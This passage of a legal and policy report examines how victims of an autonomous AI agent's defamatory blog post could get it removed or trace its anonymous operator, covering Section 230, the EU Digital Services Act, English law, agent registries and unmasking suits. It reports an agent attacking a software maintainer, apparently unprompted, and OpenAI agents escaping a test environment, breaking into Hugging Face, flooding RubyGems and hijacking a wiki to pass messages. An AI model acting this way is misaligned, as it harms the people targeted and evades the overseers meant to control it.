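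Congress may act first. Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham have proposed a bill that would end Section 230 two years after becoming law, though it does not appear to have passed. Repeal alone would not make GitHub liable for the February post. Shambaugh would still have to prove libel, including actual malice under Colorado's rule, but his complaint would at least begin to count as evidence.

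Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't cover written accusations.

### A complaint under the EU's Digital Services Act

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a host is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about. Once it knows, for example through a complaint, it must act "expeditiously" or lose that protection.

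A target would send a notice through the electronic form that every host must provide. The notice must include the content's exact web address, an explanation of why the content is illegal, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. The host must confirm receipt, decide without undue delay and tell the sender how to challenge the decision. If it removes the post, it must normally give the account holder its reasons.

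The Act doesn't set a deadline in hours or days. A notice gives the host knowledge of illegal content only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice about a false claim that someone went to prison might meet this test if it included proof that they didn't. Most of MJ Rathbun's post is opinion, and a notice about those parts would not meet it. Whether content is illegal also depends on other law, usually that of a member state, so Shambaugh would have had to explain which country's law the post broke.

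If the host refuses to remove the content, the target can use the host's internal complaints system, which larger platforms must offer free, or go to a certified dispute body, which normally has 90 days to reach a non-binding decision. A national court can order removal, and in a clear case a German court may grant a temporary injunction within weeks. The duties to assess "systemic risks" that Villanueva discusses apply only to very large platforms and search engines, and would do little about one blog post.

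### England's defence for website operators

Section 5 of England's Defamation Act 2013 gives the "operator" of a website a defence if it did not post the statement itself. "Operator" here means the host, not the person running the agent. The claimant can defeat the defence by showing that they couldn't identify the poster well enough to sue, that they sent a valid notice of complaint, and that the host didn't follow the timetable in the accompanying regulations.

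Suppose a British maintainer had been the target and had complained to GitHub on Wednesday 11 February. The notice would have to state what the words meant, why they were defamatory, and which parts were factually wrong or were opinions without factual support. GitHub would have 48 hours, not counting weekends, to forward it to the account's owner. If GitHub had no private electronic way to contact the owner, it would have to remove the post within the same 48 hours.

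The owner would then have until midnight on Wednesday 18 February, the fifth day after GitHub's message, either to agree to removal or to refuse and give GitHub a full name and postal address. If the owner didn't reply properly, GitHub would have to remove the post by Friday 20 February. If the owner refused and gave their details, the post could stay up. GitHub would give the target those details only if the owner consented or the target obtained a court order.

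This procedure suits unsupervised agents surprisingly well. An agent that reads its own email could answer GitHub's message, but it has no name and address of its own to give, and the host must disregard obviously false details. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward after six days and still withheld their name, so GitHub would probably have taken the post down under this timetable.

The procedure is optional, though, and a host that ignores it loses only this defence. It could still rely on others, including one for hosts that did not know about the unlawful material. GitHub operates the thread under a pull request, but it is unclear whether it also "operates" a user's GitHub Pages site. English courts hear libel claims against foreign companies only if England is clearly the most appropriate place to sue, so most Americans could not bring a claim there. Under a 2010 statute, American courts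 won't enforce a foreign libel judgment against a host if Section 230 would have protected it in the United States.

### Lawful criticism and removal on notice

EFF's objection to the Ninth Circuit ruling applies to any rule that exposes hosts to more litigation. A host earns almost nothing from a single post and can end the risk by deleting it, so it has a reason to give in to spurious legal threats. In *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever* (2026), Doctorow thinks small, well-managed communities are especially vulnerable. GitHub, which has its own interest in the matter, argued in *Don’t leave developers behind in the Section 230 debate* (2023) that developers rely on Section 230 to collaborate.

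These are predictions, but copyright complaints offer some evidence for them. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), found that nearly a third of the automated removal requests they examined were of questionable validity. That figure doesn't show how often hosts removed material wrongly, but it does suggest that a legal right to complain will attract many bad complaints, which agents can now write. MJ Rathbun's operator could have set the agent to report every post Shambaugh wrote about the affair.

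Defenders of host liability reply that removal on notice is much narrower than a duty to screen. A notice concerns one page and comes with an explanation, whereas screening would require GitHub to judge every comment before anyone had objected. The Digital Services Act forbids a general duty to monitor, and the Ninth Circuit treated claims based on such a duty as barred. But in *Russmedia* (December 2025), the EU's highest court held that an online marketplace must check for advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them. It is uncertain how far this requirement extends beyond marketplaces.

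The reply is right about the amount of material at risk, but it does little for a page that has drawn a complaint, because the host still has to guess whether the accusation is true and deletion is still the easy choice. England's procedure handles this better because the host doesn't have to guess. A critic can keep a post online by telling the host who they are. Giving a name is a real burden for a whistleblower who trusts nobody with it, but a small one for the operator of a blogging agent.

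## The view that every agent should be traceable to a person, and the case for anonymity

Under England's procedure, posters are asked for their names only after somebody has complained. Supporters of traceability want the name on record before an agent posts anything, so that the target of an attack, or at least a court, can find the person responsible. Each agent would carry an identifier that other people's systems can check and that links the agent to a human or a company. Opponents reply that a register of everyone who publishes through software would endanger people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and that the worst operators would never sign up.

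### The case for traceability

Within days of the attack, before the operator had come forward, Shambaugh called for policy on "AI identification, operator liability and ownership traceability" and wanted platforms to enforce it. His argument is about reputation more than compensation. Ars Technica had a reputation to protect after publishing invented quotations, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator could have deleted the agent and started again under another name. "Without identity, who would we punish or know to ignore?" Shambaugh asked. He doubts that AI companies' safety filters can substitute for traceability, because people can run open models on their own computers.

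The academic proposals are older. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggested identifiers for instances, its term for particular running copies of an AI system. Knowing the model's name is not enough, because two copies of the same model can behave quite differently if users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), whose co-authors include the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, argues that attributing an agent's actions to a person or company can also help others decide whether to trust the agent.

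Ordinary user accounts are not enough to trace an agent's actions to a person. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, note that an agent may log in once and then take thousands of actions across several services, sometimes for more than one person. An account log would show which account acted, but not who had authorised the action or who had changed the agent's instructions since. They want records that follow an agent over time and across systems.

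An incident in July 2026 gave supporters another argument. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced on 16 July that a swarm of agents had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that the next attack may come from someone who hides their involvement.

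### How an identifier would work

Hadfield and her co-authors describe a design from an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Other proposals differ in who runs the system, but most follow roughly the same steps.

The operator first registers with the issuer of the identifiers. In the workshop's design, this is an independent registry. In China, it is CNNIC, the national registry for internet names, according to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which describes a system already in deployment. The registry checks the operator's identity, much as a bank checks a new customer's. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) would use a zero-knowledge proof for this, a mathematical method of showing that someone has passed an identity check without revealing their name. That protects privacy well, but somebody must still be able to recover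 the name, or no one could comply with a court order to disclose it.

The registry then ties an identifier to the operator, usually with a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Shambaugh improvised a crude version of this check when he was looking for MJ Rathbun's operator. He asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This would have proved control of the account without revealing a name, and he told people they could stay anonymous. A registry would add a third party who knew the operator's name.

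When the agent opens an account or submits a post, it signs the request and the site checks the signature. A protocol called Web Bot Auth already does this for automated visitors. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* compares it to checking a police badge against a database instead of trusting a costume. But Web Bot Auth identifies the company behind a bot, and a victim of MJ Rathbun would have needed to reach an individual.

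The workshop's identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means that an agent has a different one for each site, so that two sites can't combine their records to track it. A site could ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or ask for more information from a profile the agent has registered. The profile might list the models the agent uses and what its operator has authorised it to do.

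The site would not normally learn the operator's name. A neutral third party could hold it and release it only through due process, if the agent had caused harm. *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares this to paying by credit card. The shop can see that the card is valid, but only the bank knows whose it is, and the bank reveals the name only when legally required to.

Anyone can duplicate an OpenClaw agent by copying its files, and if those files included the private key, two agents could act under one identifier. Hadfield and colleagues say a workable system must record an agent's ancestry and permissions through copying, splitting and merging, whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they don't specify how. One approach would be to give every copy its own short-lived key and a record of its parent. A victim would rarely care which copy had attacked them if the same person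 ran both, but would care a great deal if the operator had given one to a friend, because the record might still point to the operator. If two people merged their agents, the registry would need both names or a rule for deciding which person was responsible.

### The February post with a credential

If GitHub had required a credential for machine accounts in February, MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to prove their identity to a registry before the agent submitted any code. The agent could still have published its attack on 11 February, because a credential doesn't control what its holder writes. But an operator who knew their name was on file might have read the blog more often, and this deterrent is probably the main benefit of the scheme.

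Shambaugh could have complained to the registry the same morning without knowing who the operator was. If the registry had forwarded his complaint, the operator would have had specific notice of what was wrong with the post and would have found it harder to plead ignorance later. If its rules allowed, the registry could also have suspended the credential, and GitHub could have stopped accepting the agent's posts. If the agent's profile had listed its models, Shambaugh would have known which AI companies to contact, though not which company's model had written the attack.

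The credential would have given Shambaugh a way to reach the operator and perhaps to stop the agent, but he would have needed a legal order to get the operator's name. A judge who wanted to see a viable claim might well have refused to grant one, because most of the post was opinion and Colorado would probably have required Shambaugh to prove actual malice.

It is also possible that nobody would have asked MJ Rathbun for a credential. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter checks for more consequential actions, such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. A hobbyist's blog about software would look harmless by comparison.

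### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The federal bill closest to these ideas is the AI AGENT Act, from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Some sources call it a discussion draft and others a numbered bill because Warner released a draft on 29 June 2026 and then introduced the bill on 21 July. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists it as S. 5051, with Warner as its only sponsor, and shows that it was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It does not appear to have passed the Senate by early December 2026. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that an objection blocked one of Warner's AI bills around 1 October, but the title's phrase "AI safety bill" fits other parts of his legislative package better than this one.

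The bill is mostly about competition. It would let people choose their own agent, instead of the platform's, to shop or manage accounts on a large platform. In return, providers of such agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Senator Mark Warner's office calls this a registry for "trusted AI agents" in its announcement, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The June text, which his office published as *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would let the FTC accept self-attestation, meaning that providers vouch for themselves. The FTC or an approved private body would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration, and the FTC could remove providers that broke the rules.

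The June draft does not expressly require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, although CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that it would. The draft would require platforms to be able to verify that a request comes on behalf of a user. It would also require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or write standards for checking an agent's identity and registration. Rules based on those provisions might well lead to a name being recorded somewhere.

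The Act would probably not have covered MJ Rathbun, even if it had been in force. It applies to consumer-facing platforms that had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in at least one month of the past year. GitHub has well over 50 million accounts worldwide, but probably fewer than 50 million American users.

The draft can cover self-hosted agents, because it counts a user who runs an agent for themselves as a provider. But its definition covers only agents that act for that user in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". MJ Rathbun, which had its own account and an instruction to stop asking questions, hardly fits that description. An operator could therefore fall outside the law by being careless.

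The draft also requires agents to be registered before they can use the special interface that platforms would have to build for them. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, goes further and states that only registered agents could access large platforms, but the draft says that a platform "may" turn unregistered agents away. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the introduced bill doesn't address agents that control a person's browser and use a site as that person would. MJ Rathbun's use of GitHub's ordinary command-line tool seems to fall into a similar gap.

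Registration would not have helped Shambaugh much in any case, since the agent owes its duties to its user. It must follow the user's directions, avoid foreseeable harm to the user and keep records that the user can see. The user can also tell it to delete those records, even though the target of an attack would want them. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, adds that the draft would require reliable records of agents' reasoning, which do not yet exist.

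### The NIST work on agent identity

NIST, the federal body that writes technical standards, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, before Warner's bill and six days after the attack on Shambaugh. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a concept paper on identity and authorisation, open for comment until 2 April. The concept paper examines whether existing login standards suit agents that run continuously and use several systems in sequence. One such standard is OAuth, which lets a person give an app limited access to an account without handing over the password. The concept paper also covers how to limit an agent's permissions, log its actions and cut off its access.

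This work mainly addresses whether an agent has permission to act. MJ Rathbun had permission to use its GitHub account and website, so even a perfect authorisation system would have allowed the post. The logging and revocation standards would be more useful to a victim, provided someone other than the operator could use them.

NIST's guidelines are voluntary, but claimants' lawyers will probably cite them as evidence of what reasonable care requires, according to National Law Review. An operator who ignored a well-known standard for identifying agents might then find a negligence claim harder to defend against. That is still some way off, since *AI Identity*, a review from April 2026, found that no technical standard covered the whole process by which a person delegates authority to an agent.

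### The case for anonymity

American law strongly protects people who publish anonymously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002) concerned a rule closer to an agent registry. The village required people to register for a permit before going door to door to promote a cause, and the court struck the rule down, partly because it took away their anonymity.

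If an operator is responsible for an agent's libels because the agent's words count as the operator's, the agent's lawful criticism should count as the operator's too. A government that accepts this reasoning would have trouble defending a registry as a restriction on software rather than speakers. Goodman thinks the AI AGENT Act avoids the most serious free speech arguments because it deals only with commerce. A law aimed at posts like the one about Shambaugh would have to address those arguments.

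Agents can also help people who need to hide. A nurse who wants to expose unsafe staffing at her hospital might worry that colleagues will recognise her prose, and an agent could write the post in a different style. In MJ Rathbun's case, Shambaugh could tell the operator's own writing from the agent's by its spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes. He also found clues to the operator's location and demographic, but chose not to publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt. *Private Again* (2026) makes a related argument about shopping. An agent that browses and pays for someone can hide that person from the shop, which then can't discriminate against them. The article also raises the question of how the law could control abuse without forcing everyone to identify themselves, which is a fair question for publishing too.

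The records could also leak. Discord reported in October 2025 that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed photographs of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to prove their age. A registry of agent operators would be an attractive target, since some of the people in it would have powerful enemies. Even systems built for privacy can reveal information that helps identify people. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* notes that the European Union's planned identity wallets add a persistent device identifier, which could help someone link a person's separate activities.

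South Korea has tried something like escrow for human commenters. From 2007 it required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted, though they could still use nicknames. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two services run by one company. The following year the country's Constitutional Court struck the rule down, finding no clear fall in illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign sites. Korean websites held a lot of identity data themselves, so an independent registry might be safer. But an agent could move to foreign sites even more easily than those users did.

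Goodman also worries about the FTC running the registry. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. She expects a more politicised FTC after the ruling and thinks the bill's registration requirement may assume the agency is more independent than it will be. Critics of the government would have reason to hesitate before registering a publishing agent with the FTC.

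Opponents also argue that registries bind people who were already inclined to follow rules. OpenClaw is free, and an operator can run it without telling anyone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) estimates that the EU's register of high-risk AI systems probably misses most agents, because it covers only a listed set of uses. An unregistered agent can also pose as a human. Tang and Saadé observe that agents can behave so much like people that tests such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop bots, are no longer enough. A site that wanted to catch every hidden agent might have to ask all its users to prove they were human, which would burden people who had never run an agent, as Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge. Supporters can fairly answer that number plates are useful even though some drivers steal them. But MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous even when they came forward, and would probably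 have avoided registering.

A registry may be unnecessary if existing law is sufficient. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* treats it as settled that the law attributes an agent's actions to its owner. This is a good reason not to invent a new kind of liability for agents, but a weaker argument against identifiers, because the rule helps only a victim who can find the owner.

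### Legal orders and unregistered agents

The two sides are closer on secrecy than their slogans make it seem. Most of the academic proposals would keep the person's name from the public and the site, and Shambaugh's call for traceability doesn't require public names either. If a registry could keep names safe and released them only on a judge's order, many defenders of anonymity would have less to fear from it than from current practice, where sites may hold users' details themselves.

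They would still disagree about when a judge should give the order. A test strict enough to protect the nurse would also protect MJ Rathbun's operator, whose agent wrote mostly opinion. If the test were loose enough to have given Shambaugh a name, a hospital could unmask the nurse by filing a doubtful libel suit. No credential can separate these cases, so the value of escrow depends more on the court's test than on the cryptography. A registry that could pass on complaints and suspend agents without naming anyone would avoid part of the problem, but it would need some protection against false complaints, or the hospital could use them to silence the nurse.

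The harder disagreement is over whether sites would turn away agents without credentials. Hadfield and colleagues would start with voluntary adoption and let each site decide what to check. *How to Count AIs* argues that a registry needs laws requiring agents that take economically significant actions to carry credentials, and requiring businesses to check them. It suggests joint liability for businesses that don't check. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach prefers an incentive. Under his proposal, as *Law at the Speed of AI* describes it, operators who registered their agents more fully would gain legal protections.

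Some sites have their own reasons to refuse unidentified agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that its agent had failed to identify itself properly. Shops and banks lose money to fraudulent or unwanted agents, and Hadfield and colleagues cite a report from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that requests from AI agents had grown by more than 1,700 per cent. A free web host has much less reason to refuse them, because Section 230 protects it from most claims over what an agent publishes and an identity check would drive away some human users. Voluntary credentials will therefore probably spread first among businesses that handle payments, and agents will still be able to publish on a blog without them.

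## Can the operator be found?

Without a credential to check, the target of an attack has to rely on whatever traces the agent left. Some traces help show whether a person directed what the agent wrote, and others help show who runs it. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the other. Shambaugh has a fairly good idea of how the February post came about, but nobody has publicly named the operator. In September 2026, outside researchers named the company whose agents had flooded a software service but could not say why the agents had done it.

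### Whether a person directed the February post

Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack by itself, and a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered it or saw it coming and approved. He gave the remaining 5 per cent to the possibility that there was no agent and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot by hand. These are the target's own estimates, but he lists the evidence for each explanation.

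The best evidence is the 59 hours of unbroken activity, with the attack eight hours in, because the record comes from GitHub rather than the operator. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract it, and Shambaugh put the data online for others to check. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night. Nobody works like that by hand, so an estimate of 5 per cent for a human impostor looks too high. But the operator could still have ordered the attack in the seventh hour, because GitHub's public data doesn't include the operator's messages to the agent.

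Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which can sometimes reveal an operator's time zone. He thinks the result mostly reflected when American users were active, because the agent spent much of its time responding to other people.

The agent researched Shambaugh and produced back-to-back posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have. The posts are full of habits typical of AI writing, such as bold text, lists and short lead-in questions. The operator's post rambles and contains spelling mistakes. It also has curly apostrophes where the agent's posts have plain ones. Shambaugh infers that the operator wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in, though a phone could also have produced the curly apostrophes. This is good evidence that a model wrote the attack and a person wrote the later explanation. It doesn't show whose idea the attack was, because an operator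 who ordered it would have let the model do the writing.

In the copy of the soul document that Shambaugh reprinted, the apostrophes are straight except in the paragraph headed "Don't stand down", where they are curly. That paragraph was therefore probably added to the file in a different way from the rest. The operator may have typed it on a phone or pasted it from a document, or the agent may have copied it from a web page. This is weak evidence, but it concerns the paragraph that told the agent to push back.

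There is less evidence about whether the agent acted on its own or was directed to attack. The agent apologised and isn't known to have attacked anyone else, which doesn't fit a troll. The post stayed up after the apology, so perhaps nobody was paying attention. There was also little reason to expect a dispute over a charting library to go viral. On the other hand, the operator took six days to come forward, stayed anonymous and offered only a half-hearted apology. Someone also created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN, which offered a way to profit from the publicity. Shambaugh suspects opportunists, and the timing supports him, since the coin appeared an hour or two after the story took off on the forum Hacker News. One commenter on his blog thinks a role-playing human was involved because the attack differs so much in tone from the agent's other posts, though those posts may not have been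 about anything likely to provoke an angry response.

Nobody has verified the operator's version of events. The soul document they released matches the one the agent published, apart from several lines missing at the end of the agent's copy, and the agent wrote in GitHub comments that it had received corrective guidance only after the attack. But the operator controlled the agent and its accounts, so these are not independent sources. Posting on the agent's blog showed only that the operator could upload to it.

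Shambaugh's preference for the autonomous explanation seems reasonable, but the 75–20 split depends largely on the operator's word and on guesses about motive. Earlier versions of the soul document and the agent's message history would be much better evidence. The operator could alter their own copies, so the model companies' records would be more reliable, if they still exist. The answer would matter in court because proof that the operator ordered the attack would be strong evidence of what they knew about its contents.

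### The records an agent leaves

Participants in a closed workshop in Washington warned of a "traceability crisis", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025). But somebody has to open the agent's accounts and pay for its computing, and several companies may keep records of both.

The retention periods below are typical rather than guaranteed, and companies can change them.

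| Record | Who holds it | How long | Where the trail ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account email address | The host, then the email company | Usually as long as the account exists | A throwaway address with no real name or phone number |
| Network (IP) addresses | The host and the internet provider | Often months; Comcast's stated period has been 180 days | A private network that keeps no logs |
| Rented server | The cloud company | Billing records for years; the server's contents until the customer deletes them | A computer at home |
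| Model use | The model company or a reseller | Prompts often for about 30 days; billing records for years | A model on the operator's own hardware |
| Payment | The bank or card issuer | In the US, identity records for five years after the account closes | A prepaid card bought with cash |

A claimant would start with GitHub, because it is the only company they know was involved. MJ Rathbun's blog used a free GitHub address, so there was no separate domain registrar to ask. Some clues are public, since every code change on GitHub carries a name, an email address and the time-zone setting of the machine that made it, but the operator can set all three to anything.

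The network addresses in GitHub's logs are more useful. If the operator rented the agent's virtual machine, the addresses would lead to a cloud company, which would know who paid for the machine. If the agent ran on a home computer, they would lead to an internet provider, which could identify the household but not the person in it who ran the agent. Mobile networks often put many customers behind one address, so the provider may also need the exact time and a port number that the host never recorded.

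A virtual private network (VPN) replaces the operator's address with its own, and many VPN companies say they keep no logs. Tor, a free network that relays traffic through several volunteers' computers, is even harder to trace. But to stay hidden, the operator has to use such a service every time. Running an agent makes it easier to slip up, because the operator might use a VPN in their own browser while the agent's scheduled jobs go out over the ordinary connection.

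Billing records for AI models may be the best lead for finding the operator of an agent like this one. The operator said they had switched between models from several companies, so more than one company might have their payment details. A claimant wouldn't know which company to ask, but one that still had its logs could search them for a distinctive sentence from the post and find the account that generated it. Some resellers give access to many companies' models through one account, so if the operator used one, it might hold the whole billing history. A model that runs on the operator's own computer leaves no billing record.

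An operator's writing style can also help identify them. In *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (2012), Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues matched anonymous text to the right one of 100,000 authors in about a fifth of cases. The method needs other writing by the same person, and it can only produce a suspect. MJ Rathbun's operator provided a writing sample by coming forward. The method doesn't work on an operator who lets the agent write everything, because there is no text of theirs to match.

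Most of these leads weaken with time. By early December 2026, ten months after the attack, the model companies had probably deleted the prompts, and the internet provider may well have deleted its address logs. Payment records probably survive. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account, but that preserves the public pages and not necessarily the login history. Even organisations that want the evidence can find that it is gone. Ruby Central, a nonprofit that looks after Ruby's package service, commissioned an independent audit of an earlier, unrelated security dispute, but the audit was inconclusive because key logs no longer existed. A claimant can immediately write to a company asking it to preserve records, though the company may not have to comply without a court order. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs for The New York Times' copyright suit.

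### Unmasking in American courts

These companies wouldn't normally give a stranger the operator's details on request. In the United States, the usual route is a "John Doe" suit, in which the claimant sues an unnamed defendant and asks the judge for permission to send subpoenas early. The claimant could then subpoena GitHub for the account's email address and login records. GitHub would normally tell the account holder, who could object through a lawyer while remaining anonymous. Section 230 wouldn't prevent this, since it limits a host's liability, not its duty to supply evidence. However, GitHub's records may only lead to another company, which the claimant would have to subpoena separately.

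Because the Constitution protects anonymous speech, many courts examine the claim before they allow a subpoena. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeal court required the claimant to try to notify the poster, identify the exact words and produce evidence for each element of the claim. The judge then weighs the poster's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the claimant's need for the name. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court left out this balancing but required the claimant to have enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, meaning enough to justify a trial.

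Neither claimant got the name they wanted. Dendrite, a software company, hadn't shown that the posts harmed it. Patrick Cahill, a town councilman, objected to posts about his "character flaws" and "mental deterioration", but the court held that no reasonable reader would take them as statements of fact. Shambaugh would face both problems. The lines about insecurity and a "little fiefdom" in the post about him resemble the remarks about Cahill, and Shambaugh's successful rebuttal makes harm harder to show. His best chance would be his argument that the post implied he had invented a personal rule.

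*Cahill* would help him in one respect, because it doesn't require proof of actual malice at this stage. The court recognised that a claimant can hardly prove what an unknown person was thinking. Colorado's strict fault rule would therefore be less of an obstacle to learning the operator's name than to winning the case.

The duty to notify the poster assumes that a person will read the notice. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to answer comments itself. If Shambaugh had posted a legal notice under the pull request, the agent might well have replied to it and the operator might never have seen it. A court could reasonably ask GitHub to email the notice to the account's registered address as well, but an agent may read that email too.

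The federal Stored Communications Act lets hosts and email companies give private litigants account records but generally not the contents of messages, even in response to a subpoena. So the operator's conversations with the agent would mostly have to come from the operator.

Costs vary too much for a firm figure, but a claimant whose request nobody opposes might spend roughly $5,000 to $15,000 and wait two to four months for the first records. A contested request can take a year and cost several times as much. Each extra company the claimant must subpoena adds weeks, so an internet provider may delete its logs before the claimant identifies it. GitHub is based in California, so a subpoena from a Colorado case would normally go through a California court. If the operator successfully objected there and Shambaugh had failed to show a basic case, Shambaugh would have to pay the operator's legal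 costs.

He would also probably need the operator's name by February 2027, because Colorado has a one-year limit on libel claims. In many American courts, suing "John Doe" does not extend the deadline for suing the real defendant.

Criminal investigators have stronger powers, including search warrants and formal demands that a company preserve its records. The February post wasn't obviously a crime, so those powers would probably not have helped Shambaugh. Investigators could use them if an agent blackmailed someone.

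### The English order

English courts can make a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires someone who got mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. The order is named after a 1973 House of Lords case in which unknown importers were bringing a chemical into the country that Norwich Pharmacal had patented, and the customs authorities knew who they were. An applicant must show that somebody arguably committed a wrong, that the applicant needs the information to seek redress, and that the respondent was involved and probably has the information. The judge then decides whether disclosure would be proportionate.

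The applicant doesn't have to prove the whole libel case, but judges look closely at the words. In *Sheffield Wednesday v. Hargreaves* (2007), directors of a football club wanted the names of people who had insulted them on a fans' website. The judge ordered disclosure for the more serious allegations and refused it for posts that were merely abusive or trivial. A British maintainer in Shambaugh's position might get an order based on the post's few checkable claims, but not on the rest of it.

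The applicant normally pays the respondent's reasonable costs as well as their own. An unopposed application might take one to three months and cost between £5,000 and £20,000. Since 2022 the rules have made it easier to bring such applications against companies abroad, but an American host may not obey an English order. The applicant can instead ask a US federal court to order disclosure for use in the English case, and that court may apply American protections for anonymous speech.

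### How researchers traced the RubyGems packages

RubyGems is a public service that distributes packages of reusable code for the Ruby programming language. On 11 and 12 May 2026, it received more than 2,000 packages that security companies could not explain, partly because the packages collected information that was already public. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (2026), published on 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx attributed the packages to OpenAI's internal agents. They worked without a subpoena, using the public packages and conversations with the affected services.

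Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as their author, and another listed a contact address beginning "openaixyz". The researchers also ran some of the packages through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, which classified them as entirely AI-generated. They acknowledge that this result doesn't point to OpenAI in particular. The names do, but anyone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could easily have faked them.

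The evidence linking the RubyGems agents to other agents was harder to fake. OpenAI had already confirmed that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used it to pass messages. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the most convincing clue to be that both sets of agents fetched similar files using similar tricks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, the strongest link was a set of 49 files that the RubyGems agents were trying to reach in June and that agents in an earlier incident had also sought. An impostor would have had to know about those files months before researchers published anything on the wiki agents.

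An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed it, saying that "our agents used the RubyGems platform to access the internet" for benign tasks, according to Geo News' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, say researchers* (2026). RubyGems had run its own investigation but still could not determine whether AI agents had created the packages. Three outsiders knew more about the packages' origin than RubyGems did because they could compare the packages with another case.

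The four-month delay occurred because investigators had nothing to compare the evidence with. OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, had listed one of the "oai" packages as malicious on 7 July, two months before the attribution. The report on the wiki agents, which provided that comparison, came out only about a week before the one on RubyGems, and three of its four writers worked on both.

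OpenAI had the agents' internal records, so it should have been able to make the link much sooner. Yet according to the researchers, it had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison sees two possibilities: OpenAI still could not find the episode in its logs after the other incidents, or it knew and decided not to say. The wiki case gives some support to the second. OpenAI confirmed that incident only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). But slow detection is also plausible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two further incidents that it rated "critical".

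The method would not have worked on MJ Rathbun. OpenAI ran many agents on similar tasks, so they left thousands of traces that researchers could compare with those of agents of known origin. A hobbyist with one agent leaves no such pattern. OpenAI also had a press office that reporters could call and a reputation that a false denial would have damaged. Identifying the company was enough because OpenAI was the operator, and a victim could sue it without learning which employee had started the agents.

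### When an operator can be found

Some operators identify themselves, as the operator of an agent that edited Wikipedia did. An operator who stays hidden can probably be found if they made at least one traceable payment or connection, the company that recorded it obeys the courts the victim can use, and the victim acts within the first few months. The victim also needs a claim strong enough to persuade a judge. A false accusation of a crime would often be enough if the victim can prove it was false. A post like the February one might not be enough, even if GitHub has the operator's home address on file.

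An operator who plans ahead can hide fairly cheaply by using a throwaway email address, a VPN, a free host and a model that runs on their own computer. But hobbyists who expect no trouble have little reason to do all of this, and many probably pay for a model with an ordinary bank card. The main obstacle for a victim trying to identify them is likely to be the cost and legal difficulty, not the operator's technical skill.

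This is partly a guess about how people run their agents. If a survey found that most OpenClaw operators used local models and hid their network addresses, technology would be a much bigger obstacle than it appears here. A published ruling on a request to unmask an agent's operator would show whether judges apply *Dendrite* and *Cahill* in the usual way when the operator says they never chose the words, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. An operator who disowns a post has a weaker argument that naming them would punish their speech, so a court might be more willing to give a victim the name.

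## Does it help to say that the author is a bot?

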